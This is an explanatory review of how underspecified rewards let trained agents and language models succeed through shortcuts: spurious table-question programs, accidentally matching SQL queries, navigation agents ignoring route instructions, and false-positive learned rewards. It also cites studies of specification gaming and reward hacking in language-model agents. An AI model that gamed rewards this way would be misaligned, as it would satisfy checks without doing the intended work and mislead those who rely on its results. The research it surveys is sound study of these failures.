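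Shortcuts can also help early in training. *FAPO* (2025), a study of language models trained on reasoning problems, examines responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. These made up 20 to 40 percent of correct responses before reinforcement learning, and during one training run their share stayed near 30 percent even as accuracy rose. The study concludes that such responses help a model improve quickly at first but can later keep it from learning to reason reliably. The maze experiment could not have shown this early benefit, because its agents had the correct trajectories from the start.

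The kind of error also matters. A shortcut in the buffer pairs an instruction with the wrong actions, much like a wrong label in supervised learning, and agents can sometimes tolerate many wrong labels. In *HIGhER* (2019), an agent learned to fetch objects from instructions such as "get a large dark blue key", and the researchers randomly corrupted the descriptions attached to its stored trajectories. When each of four attributes was wrong 20 percent of the time, only about 41 percent of the instructions were entirely right, but learning was still "relatively robust to noise". This is probably because each word was right 80 percent of the time, so the correct meaning remained the most common one. In the maze buffer, however, there could be up to nine wrong routes for every right one.

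*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) fine-tuned language models on a fixed set of worked answers, some of them wrong. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones made little difference to general reasoning, and the paper found that most steps in the wrong answers were correct and helpful. A maze shortcut, by contrast, reaches the right outcome through wrong steps. Filtering training data by outcome would therefore remove the fairly harmless examples in the language-model study but keep the harmful ones in the maze.

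### One network, 240 mazes and separate tuning

The two main agents were meant to differ only in their buffers, but they also had different hyperparameters, the settings that control training, because Agarwal and colleagues tuned each set-up separately by random search. The agent with the clean buffer had an entropy bonus of 0.034 and a learning rate of 0.0054, while the agent with shortcuts had 0.013 and 0.0093. Separate tuning gives each agent a fair chance, and both pairs of settings lie within the range searched. Tuning is therefore unlikely to account for most of the 22.8-point gap, but running both agents with the same settings would have settled the question.

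They also tested only one network design. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that learned from more varied buffers generalised better, and switching to a smaller network slightly reduced this advantage. The size of the maze effect might also depend on the network. The 2023 study also shows that variety in a buffer is not harmful in itself. The maze buffer with shortcuts was more varied than the one without, but its extra trajectories taught the wrong response to the text.

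Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the number of mazes, so its effect is another open question. *Only-IF* (2024) trained models on a fixed total of a million examples and varied how many different instructions those examples covered. Models generalised well to new instructions once the examples covered more than 1,000 instructions, or about 400 in a variant of the task. By that standard, 240 mazes are few, although they were enough for 92.6 percent success with a clean buffer. If shared structure works as the theory suggests, more mazes should strengthen the correct translation and shrink the reward gap.

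They also do not report how many test instructions appeared in training. The test mazes are new, but two mazes can have the same instruction. If the agent always started in the centre, for example, there would be only 80 shortest routes to the corners (20 orderings of the moves for each of four corners). Traps would force some longer routes, but many instructions would probably still repeat. Following a repeated instruction correctly is safe in the new maze, because it describes a safe path there, but a shortcut memorised in the old maze may run into a trap. Some of the 22.8 points could therefore come from reusing old shortcuts on familiar instructions, and the rest from misreading new ones.

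As of December 2026, the maze experiment appears to have no published replication. Recent studies in similar grid environments address different questions. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written cleaning policies on 20 layouts. One hides dirt by standing on it, and the other carries it to a bin. Their average written rewards were almost equal (24.0 and 23.9), but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6. This confirms that the written reward does not separate the two policies, but the study does not test how training on such a reward affects behaviour in new cases.

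*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests existing language models in grid environments, without adding shortcuts to their training. In a boat-race task, explicitly telling one model to complete laps did not remove the gap between the reward it earned and the intended result, so an unclear instruction was not the main cause. The test had no comparison model trained on a stricter reward, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from training.

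## Table questions answered correctly by the wrong program

The researchers deliberately built shortcuts into the maze experiment, but shortcuts arise on their own when a model learns to answer questions about tables by writing short programs, as in the medal example.

Researchers call this task semantic parsing. Training on correct programs would require experts to write thousands of them, so many projects collect only answers. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) introduced one such dataset, WikiTableQuestions, which has 18,496 trivia questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and workers in a second task answered them. The reward depends only on whether a program returns the recorded answer.

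### Thousands of accepted programs per question

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give the example of a table of athletics results. Its relevant columns are:

| Position | Time | Venue | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 47.12 | Hungary | 2001 |
| 1st | 46.69 | Finland | 2003 |
| 11th | 46.62 | Germany | 2005 |
| 1st | 182.05 | Thailand | 2007 |
| 7th | 180.32 | China | 2008 |

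The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", and the answer is Thailand. A correct program keeps the rows with position "1st" and returns the venue of the last one. Another program takes the first-place finish with the longest time, which was also in Thailand. A third subtracts 1 from the year in the bottom row and returns the venue for 2007.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, while the number of different answers they can return grows much more slowly. Many programs therefore return the same answer. Pasupat and Liang built a search that finds all programs within a size limit that return the right answer. It found about 25,000 per question on average.

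Many of these programs do the same correct calculation in different ways. Pasupat and Liang had a hand-written correct program for each of 252 questions, and on average about 3,000 programs were equivalent to it. That suggests roughly seven in eight accepted programs were shortcuts, though the two averages come from different sets of questions and the counts vary enormously between questions.

For some questions, every accepted program is probably a shortcut. The search could produce the hand-written program for only 76 percent of the first 300 questions. Many of the others needed an operation the programming language lacked, or common sense, such as knowing that "Quarter-final" is better than "Round of 16". A model that writes programs in this language can earn a reward on those questions mainly by accident.

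### Filtering out the shortcuts

A shortcut usually gives a wrong answer once the table changes, so Pasupat and Liang made altered tables by resampling the cells in each column. In one altered table, Germany finishes first in 2003 with a time of 180.32, and China finishes first in 2005 with a time of 47.12. The correct program now returns China, while the program that looks for the longest time returns Germany.

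They generated 30 altered tables per question and grouped the programs that gave the same answers on all 30. They then picked the five tables that best distinguished the groups, asked crowd workers to answer the question for each, and discarded every program whose answers differed from the workers'.

Taking the answers from the hand-written programs instead of from workers removed 98.3 percent of the shortcuts. Workers made mistakes and sometimes read the question differently on an altered table. Their answers eliminated every program for 11.3 percent of the questions and the correct programs for 9 percent. For the remaining questions, the filter removed 92.1 percent of the shortcuts. Allowing one disagreement reduced the share of questions left with no program to 3 percent, but the filter then removed only 78 percent of the shortcuts.

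Later methods avoid paying for new answers. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses a dataset in which each sentence comes with four images, and requires a program to be right on all four. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) adds a reward for translating a phrase the same way in related sentences. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) discards programs whose results differ greatly from those of the other candidates. It relies on shortcut programs giving different results from one another, so it could fail where many share the same flaw.

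### Training with the shortcuts left in

Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, introduced MAPO, the algorithm that the maze agents used. MAPO keeps a memory of accepted programs for each question and does not filter out shortcuts. If π_B is the total probability that the model gives to the stored programs, then

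expected return = π_B × (average reward inside the memory) + (1 − π_B) × (average reward outside it)

MAPO calculates the left-hand part from the stored programs and estimates the right-hand part by sampling new ones. Early in training, π_B is close to zero, which would give the stored programs almost no influence, so the algorithm raises it to a fixed minimum. Its search also never tries the same program twice. When either feature was removed, accuracy stayed below 10 percent.

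MAPO weights each program in the memory by its current probability, while iterative maximum likelihood weights them all equally. Liang and colleagues warn that for the question "what is two times two", equal weighting would reinforce 2+2 as strongly as 2×2. On validation questions from WikiTableQuestions, equal weighting reached 36.8 percent accuracy (standard deviation 0.5 over five runs), marginal likelihood 39.7 (0.3) and MAPO 42.3 (0.3). The order was the same on WikiSQL, a larger collection with simpler questions, at 70.1, 70.7 and 72.2 percent.

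Equal weighting had helped in one part of the task that Guu and colleagues studied, but it did poorly here, perhaps because the questions share structure. Across thousands of questions, training can make consistent translations more probable than shortcuts. Weighting by probability increases that advantage, while equal weighting keeps training the model towards every stored shortcut. This explanation remains a guess, because Liang and colleagues did not count shortcuts in the trained models.

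MAPO still learned some shortcuts. Agarwal and colleagues list questions that a MAPO model and a model trained with their own method, MeRL, both answered correctly with different programs:

| Question | MAPO's program | MeRL's program |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the first oldest living president? | Return the president in the top row | Find the earliest date in the column for becoming the oldest living president, and return that president |
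| What tree is the most dense in India? | Return the densest tree in the table | Keep the rows whose location includes India, then return the densest tree |

The program that returns the top row gives the correct answer only if the table is sorted by date. The program that ignores the restriction to India is right because the densest tree in the table happens to grow in India.

### A learned reward for ranking accepted programs

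Agarwal and colleagues changed MAPO in two steps. They first improved the search by using equal weighting to fill the memory before training with MAPO. They call this combination MAPOX.

They then added an auxiliary reward to distinguish between accepted programs:

R_φ(a | x, y) = φᵀf(a, x) · R(a | x, y)

Here f(a, x) is a list of 11 numbers, called features, that describe the program. They include the share of names, numbers and dates from the question that the program uses, the share of matching columns it uses, and a measure of its length. The list φ holds one weight for each feature, and φᵀf is the weighted sum. Because the original reward R multiplies this sum, a program with the wrong answer still gets 0.

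Suppose a program gets 0.6 for using the density column and 0.4 for using "India" (the weights are invented and the features simplified). The correct program for the tree question uses both and gets 1.0, while the shortcut uses only the density column and gets 0.6. The original reward gives both programs 1.

Nobody labels the correct programs, so the weights have to come from elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues choose them by how well the resulting model does on validation questions. MeRL, short for meta reward-learning, repeats the following steps, where θ stands for the model's parameters and α and β are step sizes:

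1. Draw a batch of training questions and a batch of validation questions. Sample programs from the model for both and store the accepted ones.
2. Update the model once on the training batch, using the auxiliary reward: θ′ = θ + α∇_θ O_train(θ, φ).
3. Update the reward weights to increase the new model's success on the validation batch under the original reward: φ′ = φ + β∇_φ O_val(θ′).
4. Keep θ′ and φ′ and start again.

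The validation objective O_val does not contain φ directly. The weights affect it only through the model update in step 2, so the chain rule gives the gradient. For the weight on feature k, it is proportional to

Σ f_k(a) · [∇_θ π_θ(a | x) · ∇_θ′ O_val(θ′)]

where the sum runs over the stored training programs. The bracket is the dot product of two directions: the parameter change that makes program a more probable, and the change that raises validation success. If reinforcing programs that use names from the question also tends to help on validation questions, the weight on that feature rises.

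BoRL, the alternative, uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching over settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. It picks weights φ, keeps only the highest-ranked programs in the memory, trains a model on them and measures its validation accuracy. It then chooses the next weights using a statistical model of all the results so far. Agarwal and colleagues ran 512 trials for WikiTableQuestions and 384 for WikiSQL. BoRL can search widely and optimise accuracy directly, even though accuracy has no usable gradient. MeRL needs much less computation and can change the reward during training.

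### When validation success can identify a shortcut

Validation success helps when a shortcut works only because of a coincidence in one table. Reinforcing "return the densest tree in the table" teaches the model to ignore place names, which will produce wrong answers on many other questions, while reinforcing the correct program teaches it to use those names.

The method cannot detect a shortcut that also works on the validation tables, because validation checks only the answers. If most tables listed events in date order, "return the top row" would correctly answer most questions about what came first, and validation success would count in its favour. The stored validation programs can include shortcuts too. Agarwal and colleagues argue that MeRL is less susceptible to these because the reward can affect validation success only through an update on training questions. That should help with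 one-off accidents, but not with shortcuts that work on both the training and validation sets.

The features also limit what the reward can distinguish. Another of the paper's examples is the question of how many languages have "at least 20,000 speakers". MeRL's program correctly counts values greater than or equal to 20,000, while MAPO's counts only values greater than 20,000 and gets the right answer because no language has exactly 20,000 speakers. Both programs use 20,000, the same column and the same number of steps, so all 11 features are equal and the auxiliary reward cannot have separated the programs directly. MeRL's model may have learned the distinction from other questions, or the difference may be chance.

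### Small gains, partly from better search

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 ± 0.5 | 72.4 ± 0.3 |
| MAPOX (better search) | 43.3 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.4 |
| MAPOX with BoRL | 43.8 ± 0.2 | 74.2 ± 0.2 |
| MAPOX with MeRL | 44.1 ± 0.2 | 74.8 ± 0.2 |

On WikiTableQuestions, better search accounts for 0.4 of the 1.2-point gain from MAPO to MeRL, and the learned reward accounts for the other 0.8. On WikiSQL, search accounts for 1.8 of the 2.4 points and the learned reward for 0.6. The standard error of each difference is between 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the learned reward's contribution is probably real on both datasets. The 0.4-point gain from search on WikiTableQuestions could be due to chance or to extra training, since the MAPOX model for that dataset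 started from a finished MAPO model.

MeRL's 0.8-point gain amounts to about 35 of the 4,344 test questions. MeRL also learned from the answers to the validation questions, and Agarwal and colleagues do not compare it with simply adding those questions to the training set.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the same features could repair a model after training. They used validation questions to train a linear function that re-ranked the candidate programs from each MAPOX model. Re-ranking by the features alone lowered test accuracy by 3.0 points, while combining them with the model's own probabilities raised it by 0.2 points. They point out that re-ranking is harder than scoring programs during training, because the original reward has already excluded programs with wrong answers during training, but at test time nobody knows which those are.

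### Why the maze effect looks so much larger

The 22.8-point maze gap compares training with and without shortcuts. The gains on table questions measure only how much an auxiliary reward recovers, so the comparable maze figure is MeRL's 4.7-point gain. This is still about six times the 0.8-point gain on WikiTableQuestions.

Part of the difference comes from how each test measures success. A table question counts as correct whenever the answer matches, so replacing a lucky program with the intended one does not change the score. In the maze, however, a route that ignores the instruction will often hit a trap.

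Many failures on tables are also unrelated to shortcuts. Pasupat and Liang could write a correct program for only 84 percent of the questions they attempted, and the test tables have unfamiliar column names. The maze agent, by contrast, reached 92.6 percent without shortcuts, so almost all of its extra failures came from them. The number of training cases may also matter, since inconsistent shortcuts have more chance to cancel out across thousands of questions than across 240 mazes.

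The reward gap for these tasks is unknown, because Agarwal and colleagues did not train a model on a strict check. They could have done so on WikiSQL, which includes a correct program for every question. Liang and colleagues list several parsers trained on those programs, the best of which scored 78.5 percent. That is 3.7 points more than MeRL, but the parser also had a different design.

Liang and colleagues mention a parser that reached 45.9 percent accuracy on WikiTableQuestions after people helped prune its training programs. Their best single model scored 43.8 percent and a combination of ten models scored 46.3 percent, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning. Agarwal and colleagues cite *It was the training data pruning too!* (2018) among papers showing that better search and human pruning significantly affect final performance.

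### Accidental matches in current text-to-SQL training

These scores come from the small networks of 2018 and 2019. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models to write SQL, the standard database language. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 to 93.8 percent accuracy on a corrected version of BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases with several tables. Humans score 92.96 percent on BIRD.

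The usual reward is 1 if the model's query and a reference query return the same result on an example database. As before, a wrong query can earn this reward by accident. To measure how often this happens, Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL, which looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. Over 300 training steps, it found such a database for 32.8 percent of the accepted queries on average, and this share did not fall as the model improved. If the reward accepts 80 percent of a model's queries, the acceptance gap is about 26 points.

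In one case, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

The true share could be higher, because VeriEQL checks only databases up to a limited size and sometimes runs out of time. It could also be lower if some of the databases VeriEQL constructs would never occur in practice. *SpotIt* (2025), which uses formal verification to score ten text-to-SQL systems, excludes degenerate cases in which one query returns nothing and the other returns a missing value.

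In *Reward Blindness*, Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that errors can persist when they do not change the result. They simulated GRPO training with two kinds of error that occurred independently. Errors in combining tables began at 20 percent of queries. In one version they never changed the result, and their rate was still 20 percent after 2,000 steps, while errors in selecting rows, which usually did change the result, had fallen to 0.4 percent. When 30 percent of the table-combining errors changed the result, their rate fell to 5.4 percent by step 500. The simulation contained no language model, and a separate parameter controlled each kind of error. In a model with shared parameters, an error that does not change the result could still become more or less common as a side effect of other updates.

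Other false matches come from how query results are compared. *DualSQL* (2026) notes that the standard comparison ignores duplicate rows and row order, and proposes a stricter one. Zhu and Choi found that when the reference query returns no rows, a query that always returns nothing earns full reward, so they rewrote such questions.

Partial credit can make the problem worse by rewarding answers that include the correct one among wrong ones. In *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), the model CodeGemma had to name the city where a badminton player had won the most medals. It learned to return every city where she had won a medal, and it reused the query for other athletes by changing the name. This shortcut works across many questions, so training can reinforce it much more easily than a program that happens to give the right answer on one table.

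Some developers now add hand-written terms to the reward. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) rewards a query for the share of the reference query's tables, columns and other entities it uses. This resembles MeRL's entity features, but it requires a reference query and does not learn the weights.

Zhu and Choi reduced the reward from 1 to 0.8 when VeriEQL found a difference, and also penalised the model for failing to check its query against the background facts supplied with the question. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two corrected versions of the benchmark. Because Zhu and Choi tested the changes together and still gave most of the reward to queries that VeriEQL had refuted, these figures do not measure the reward gap. The test also scored queries by matching their results, so it could count a wrong query as correct if its results happened to match.

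Errors in the reference queries had a larger effect. Training on the original BIRD data lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points compared with the untrained model, while training on corrected data raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points, even without the new reward terms. A faulty reference query makes the reward wrong as well as underspecified, because the reward can then reject a correct query and accept one that repeats the fault. One model trained on uncorrected data removed duplicates correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

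## Navigation agents rewarded for arriving or for following the described route

Researchers have measured the reward gap directly in navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a building. They trained agents on two kinds of reward, one for arriving at the right place and one that also depends on how closely the agent's path matches the described route. Unlike the blind maze agent, these agents see their surroundings, so they can also guess the goal from the scene.

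### Why shortest routes hide the problem

*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes et al., 2019) starts with Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset with about 14,000 training instructions for walking through photographed buildings. Each building is a graph whose nodes are positions with a panoramic photograph and whose edges join positions an agent can walk between directly. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring node or stops.

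The dataset's creators made each route by picking a start and a goal and taking the shortest path between them. They kept only paths that had four to six edges and were at least 5 metres long. Each route has three written instructions, which average 29 words.

Because every described route is a shortest path, an agent that heads straight for the goal will usually follow the instruction too, even if it ignores every part of it except the destination. The usual metrics do not detect this shortcut. Success rate measures how often the agent stops near the goal, typically within 3 metres. Success weighted by path length (SPL) multiplies each success by the shortest distance divided by the distance walked, so it rewards direct routes.

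Jain and colleagues built a harder dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R), from pairs of R2R routes where one route ended close to the start of the other. They linked the two routes by the shortest path and joined their instructions. The combined route often doubles back. In the unseen buildings, the described route averages 20.2 metres, while the shortest path from start to goal averages 10.1 metres.

### A score for the whole route

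To measure how well an agent's path P follows the reference route R, Jain and colleagues introduced Coverage weighted by Length Score (CLS). It is the product of two numbers:

- Path coverage: PC = average over the nodes r in R of exp(−d(r, P)/d_th). Here d(r, P) is the walking distance from r to the nearest node on the agent's path, and d_th is the distance that counts as arriving.
- Length score: LS = EPL/(EPL + |EPL − PL(P)|). Here PL is a path's length, and EPL = PC × PL(R) is the length expected of a path with that coverage.

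Suppose four corridors form a square with 6-metre sides and corners A, B, C and D. The instruction describes the 18-metre route A–B–C–D, but the agent walks straight from A to D. It visits A and D, and the other two corners are each 6 metres from its path. With a distance threshold d_th of 3 metres, coverage is (1 + e⁻² + e⁻² + 1)/4 = 0.57. The expected length is 0.57 × 18 = 10.2 metres and the agent walked 6, so the length score is 10.2/(10.2 + 4.2) = 0.71. CLS is 0.57 × 0.71 = 0.40.

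CLS ignores the order in which the agent visits the nodes. Jain and colleagues write that if the reference route has no cycles and both paths start at the same node, only an exact match gets a perfect score. The square is a counterexample, because the path A–D–C–B covers every corner in 18 metres and scores 1, although it goes round the wrong way and ends at the wrong corner.

Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), a later measure, does depend on order. It pairs the points of the two paths in sequence and adds up the distances between them, choosing the pairing with the smallest total, DTW. As *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) sets out, the score is exp(−DTW/(|R| × d_th)), where |R| is the length of the reference route, here taken as its number of nodes. For the square, the scores are:

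| Path | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described route, A–B–C–D | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Direct, A–D | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Wrong way round, A–D–C–B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

### The two rewards

Jain and colleagues trained one agent on each of these rewards:

- **Arrival reward.** At every step before the last, the agent receives the reduction in its distance to the goal. At the last step it receives 1 if it is within d_th of the goal and 0 otherwise.
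- **Route reward.** The agent receives nothing until the last step. It then receives 1 if it is within d_th of the goal, plus its CLS.

On the square, the arrival reward for the direct path is 6 + 1 = 7. On the described route, the agent first moves 6 metres further from the goal and then moves 6 metres closer twice, which gives −6 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 7. The two totals are equal, so the arrival reward is underspecified. When training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, the direct path earns 6.95 and the described route 5.97, so the arrival reward favours the wrong path. The route reward still favours the described route, by 1.71 to 1.33.

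Both agents had the same network and began by imitating the described routes. Training then mixed imitation with reinforcement learning and phased out the imitation. Both agents therefore had correct trajectories to learn from, as in the maze experiment.

The rewards also differ in timing, since only the arrival reward gives feedback at every step. Jain and colleagues found that adding stepwise feedback to the route reward made no noticeable difference, but they did not test an arrival reward given only at the end.

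### Removing the instructions

Jain and colleagues tested the trained agents in unseen buildings with the full instruction, only its last five words, or no instruction. The results on R4R, with CLS as a percentage, were:

| Text given to the agent | Arrival reward: success | Arrival reward: CLS | Route reward: success | Route reward: CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 28.6 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 34.6 |
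| Last five words | 23.4 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| None | 19.0 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 23.0 |

With full instructions, the agent rewarded for arriving scored 14.2 points lower on CLS than the agent rewarded for following the route, but its success rate was 2.5 points higher. A test of arrival alone would therefore have favoured the agent that followed the route less closely. On R2R the two agents were nearly equal, with success rates of 41.1 and 40.8 percent and CLS of 47.4 and 50.9.

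Jain and colleagues conclude that the arrival agent "does not rely significantly on the instructions". This is a fair description of how it follows the route, since removing the instructions lowers its CLS by only 3.0 points, compared with 11.6 for the route agent. But both agents use the instructions to find the goal, since removing them lowers the arrival agent's success by 9.6 points and the route agent's by 10.6.

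The last five words restore nearly half of the arrival agent's lost success, probably because instructions tend to name the stopping place at the end. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, added one short instruction at a time and found that a later agent also used text unevenly. It responded strongly to instructions to stop or turn, but only modestly to instructions to head for a particular object or room.

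Random walks had a CLS of 22.3, slightly above the arrival agent's 20.4, partly because the arrival agent walked further. When a path is longer than its expected length, the CLS formula simplifies to PC² × PL(R)/PL(P), so extra walking lowers the score. The arrival agent walked 32.5 metres on average, the route agent 28.5 and the random walks 23.6. With these averages, the formula gives a coverage of roughly 0.57 for the arrival agent, 0.70 for the route agent and 0.51 for the random walks. The arrival agent therefore kept closer to the described route than the random walks did, but its longer path lowered its score. If it had walked only as far as the route agent, the 14.2-point gap between the two agents would have shrunk by about 3 points.

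The route reward improved instruction following by a similar amount in training and unseen buildings, so it did not narrow the gap between them. On new instructions in the training buildings, CLS was 40.4 for the arrival agent and 55.3 for the route agent. In unseen buildings, CLS was 20.0 points lower for the arrival agent and 20.7 points lower for the route agent.

### A gap that grows with the length of the route

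Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *BabyWalk*, again trained agents on both rewards and added two datasets, R6R and R8R, whose routes join three and four R2R routes respectively. The table gives CLS in unseen buildings, with each agent trained and tested on the same dataset. The two right-hand columns give the average nDTW, as a percentage, of the paths that reached the goal, which is the paper's success-weighted nDTW divided by the success rate.

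| Dataset | CLS, arrival reward | CLS, route reward | Reward gap | nDTW of successes, arrival reward | nDTW of successes, route reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 52.7 | 52.6 | −0.1 | 79 | 82 |
| R4R | 36.3 | 39.2 | 2.9 | 46 | 55 |
| R6R | 31.6 | 39.0 | 7.4 | 42 | 46 |
| R8R | 25.7 | 37.2 | 11.5 | 29 | 42 |

The gap on R4R is only a fifth of the one Jain and colleagues found, mostly because the arrival agent did much better. It did not wander this time, and it walked about the same distance however long the described route was. Its average path was 12.3 metres on R4R, 11.8 on R6R and 12.4 on R8R, while the route agent's average grew from 26.4 to 42.3 metres. This is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the low CLS in the original experiment.

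Rewarding agents for following the route did not help at every route length. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on R4R and tested them on longer and shorter routes. On the longer R8R routes, the agent rewarded for following the route scored higher on CLS than the one rewarded for arriving (34.6 to 27.6). On the shorter R2R routes it scored lower (34.3 to 44.2), perhaps because it had learned to keep walking.

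Their own agent, BabyWalk, splits an instruction into short pieces and carries them out one at a time. With imitation alone, it had a CLS of 27.9 on R4R. Reinforcement learning with the route reward raised this to 45.5, while the success rate rose only from 24.7 to 25.0 percent. BabyWalk also learned to cover long routes when trained only on R2R. Its CLS on R8R was then 48.7, compared with 46.0 after training on R4R, though its success-weighted nDTW was lower, at 9.8 compared with 11.1. An agent can therefore learn to follow a described route even from training routes that do not separate following from arriving, at least if it gets a route reward and takes the instruction in pieces.

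### Steering the agent back to the route

The same choice arises in imitation learning, where the training algorithm supplies a correct action at every step. This action usually follows the shortest path to the goal. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Raychaudhuri, Wani and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the action that leads to the nearest waypoint on the described route.

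The experiments used a version of R2R in which the agent moves in 25-centimetre steps. The described route differs markedly from the shortest path in only about 6 percent of episodes, but once an agent strays, the shortest way to the goal may no longer pass the places in the instruction.

In unseen buildings, route-aligned supervision raised success from 29 to 35 percent, nDTW from 0.50 to 0.54, and the share of waypoints visited from 41 to 47 percent. The gains were larger where the described route differed more from the shortest path. On a separate test set, success was 28 percent with either method.

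The stricter signal also helped the agent arrive in this experiment, but that doesn't always happen. In *ActiveVLN*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text, with GRPO on R2R and a similar dataset. On unseen R2R buildings, a reward for arrival alone gave 48.1 percent success. Adding nDTW to the reward lowered success to between 44.4 and 46.3 percent, depending on the weight given to nDTW. The comparison includes no route score, so the model may have followed the instructions better while arriving less often.

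Zhang and colleagues see their agent's varied routes to the goal as a benefit. Whether such a route is a shortcut depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks to be met at the front door may not care how the robot gets there. Jain and colleagues give the example of search and rescue, where the direct path could take a robot through an area at greater risk of collapse.

Some current reward functions favour following the described route, and others favour arriving. *VLN-R1* (2025) rewards each predicted action that matches the reference route, with more weight on the nearest steps. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) rewards arrival and penalises any distance travelled beyond the shortest path, measured as a fraction of that path's length. On the square, the penalty before weighting would be (18 − 6)/6 = 2 for the described route and 0 for the direct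 path. This penalty does little harm on R2R, but on routes like those in R4R it would discourage the agent from following the instruction.

### When there is no reference route

Many tasks have an instruction but no recorded route. For these, developers can train a model to score how well the agent's behaviour matches the text and use that score as the reward. If the model also gives high scores to behaviour that only resembles what the instruction describes, the reward is underspecified again.

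Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied rewards for following instructions in three rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using instructions from game forums. The game rewards the agent only for reaching a room's goal. A language reward adds credit for each instruction the agent completes, and a curiosity bonus encourages it to visit new states.

To separate the effect of partial matches from other faults in a learned model, Huang and colleagues also simulated the language reward by comparing the agent's behaviour with stored target trajectories. All the agents below had the curiosity bonus.

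| Language reward | Learning score (higher is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Reduced credit for partial matches, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Giving credit for partial matches was worse than giving no language reward, even though a full match still earned more. A simplified case shows one reason. If an agent chooses between a full match worth 1 and a partial match worth 0.5, the gradient towards the full match is proportional to the difference, 0.5. It would be twice as large if the partial match earned nothing.

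When order didn't matter, the agent could also get stuck. In one room the last instruction was to walk left to the door, which was locked. The agent kept trying to earn the reward for that instruction without first fetching the key.

An accurate language reward gave no significant improvement over curiosity alone, partly because the instructions did not cover every solution. For example, the curious agent found that it could jump off a cliff instead of climbing down the ladder. Without the curiosity bonus, however, agents failed in every room unless they had a language reward. The agents trained and were scored in the same rooms, so the experiments tested how a loose reward affects learning, but not whether agents generalise to new instructions.

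### False positives and false negatives

A learned reward can also fail to reward behaviour that follows the instruction. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that these false negatives do less harm than false positives, which reward the wrong behaviour. They tested models that compute the reward as the similarity between two lists of numbers, one representing the instruction and the other the agent's behaviour.

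Researchers took matching pairs of instructions and trajectories and made them mismatched by negating the instruction, reversing the trajectory, swapping the order of two tasks or removing one task. The models still gave many of the mismatched pairs high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

The researchers then trained agents in that game and in two grid-based environments, Minigrid and Crafter. In Minigrid, agents trained with the two learned rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent with no added reward and 55.5 for one with an exploration bonus. In all three environments, agents trained with either learned reward did worse than those with no added reward.

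To compare false negatives and false positives directly, they built an accurate reward for reaching each subgoal and damaged it in two ways. One version removed a given percentage of the rewarded states. The other kept them all but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the false negatives did.

However, equal error percentages can produce unequal amounts of error. On a map with 1,000 locations and five subgoals, a 20 percent error rate would remove one subgoal's reward but add 200 false rewards, worth 20 in total. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do serious damage, but not that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

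The proposed remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once, when the similarity score passes a high threshold. It subtracts the fraction of time for which the model has recently classified the instruction as complete, so a fraction of 30 percent leaves a reward of 0.7. In Minigrid, BiMI raised the score of the weaker learned reward from 12.4 to 37.5. Combined with the exploration bonus, it reached 57.7, only slightly above the 55.5 for the bonus alone. The same combination beat the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge (0.267 against 0.174) but fell short of it in Crafter (11.0 against 19.7).

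### Vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour

Recent robotics work often uses a general vision-language model to judge whether a video shows a completed task, but false positives remain common. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a yes or no answers "yes" too often. Accepting a trajectory only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in 40 hand-labelled trajectories. This is much the same idea as BiMI's threshold.

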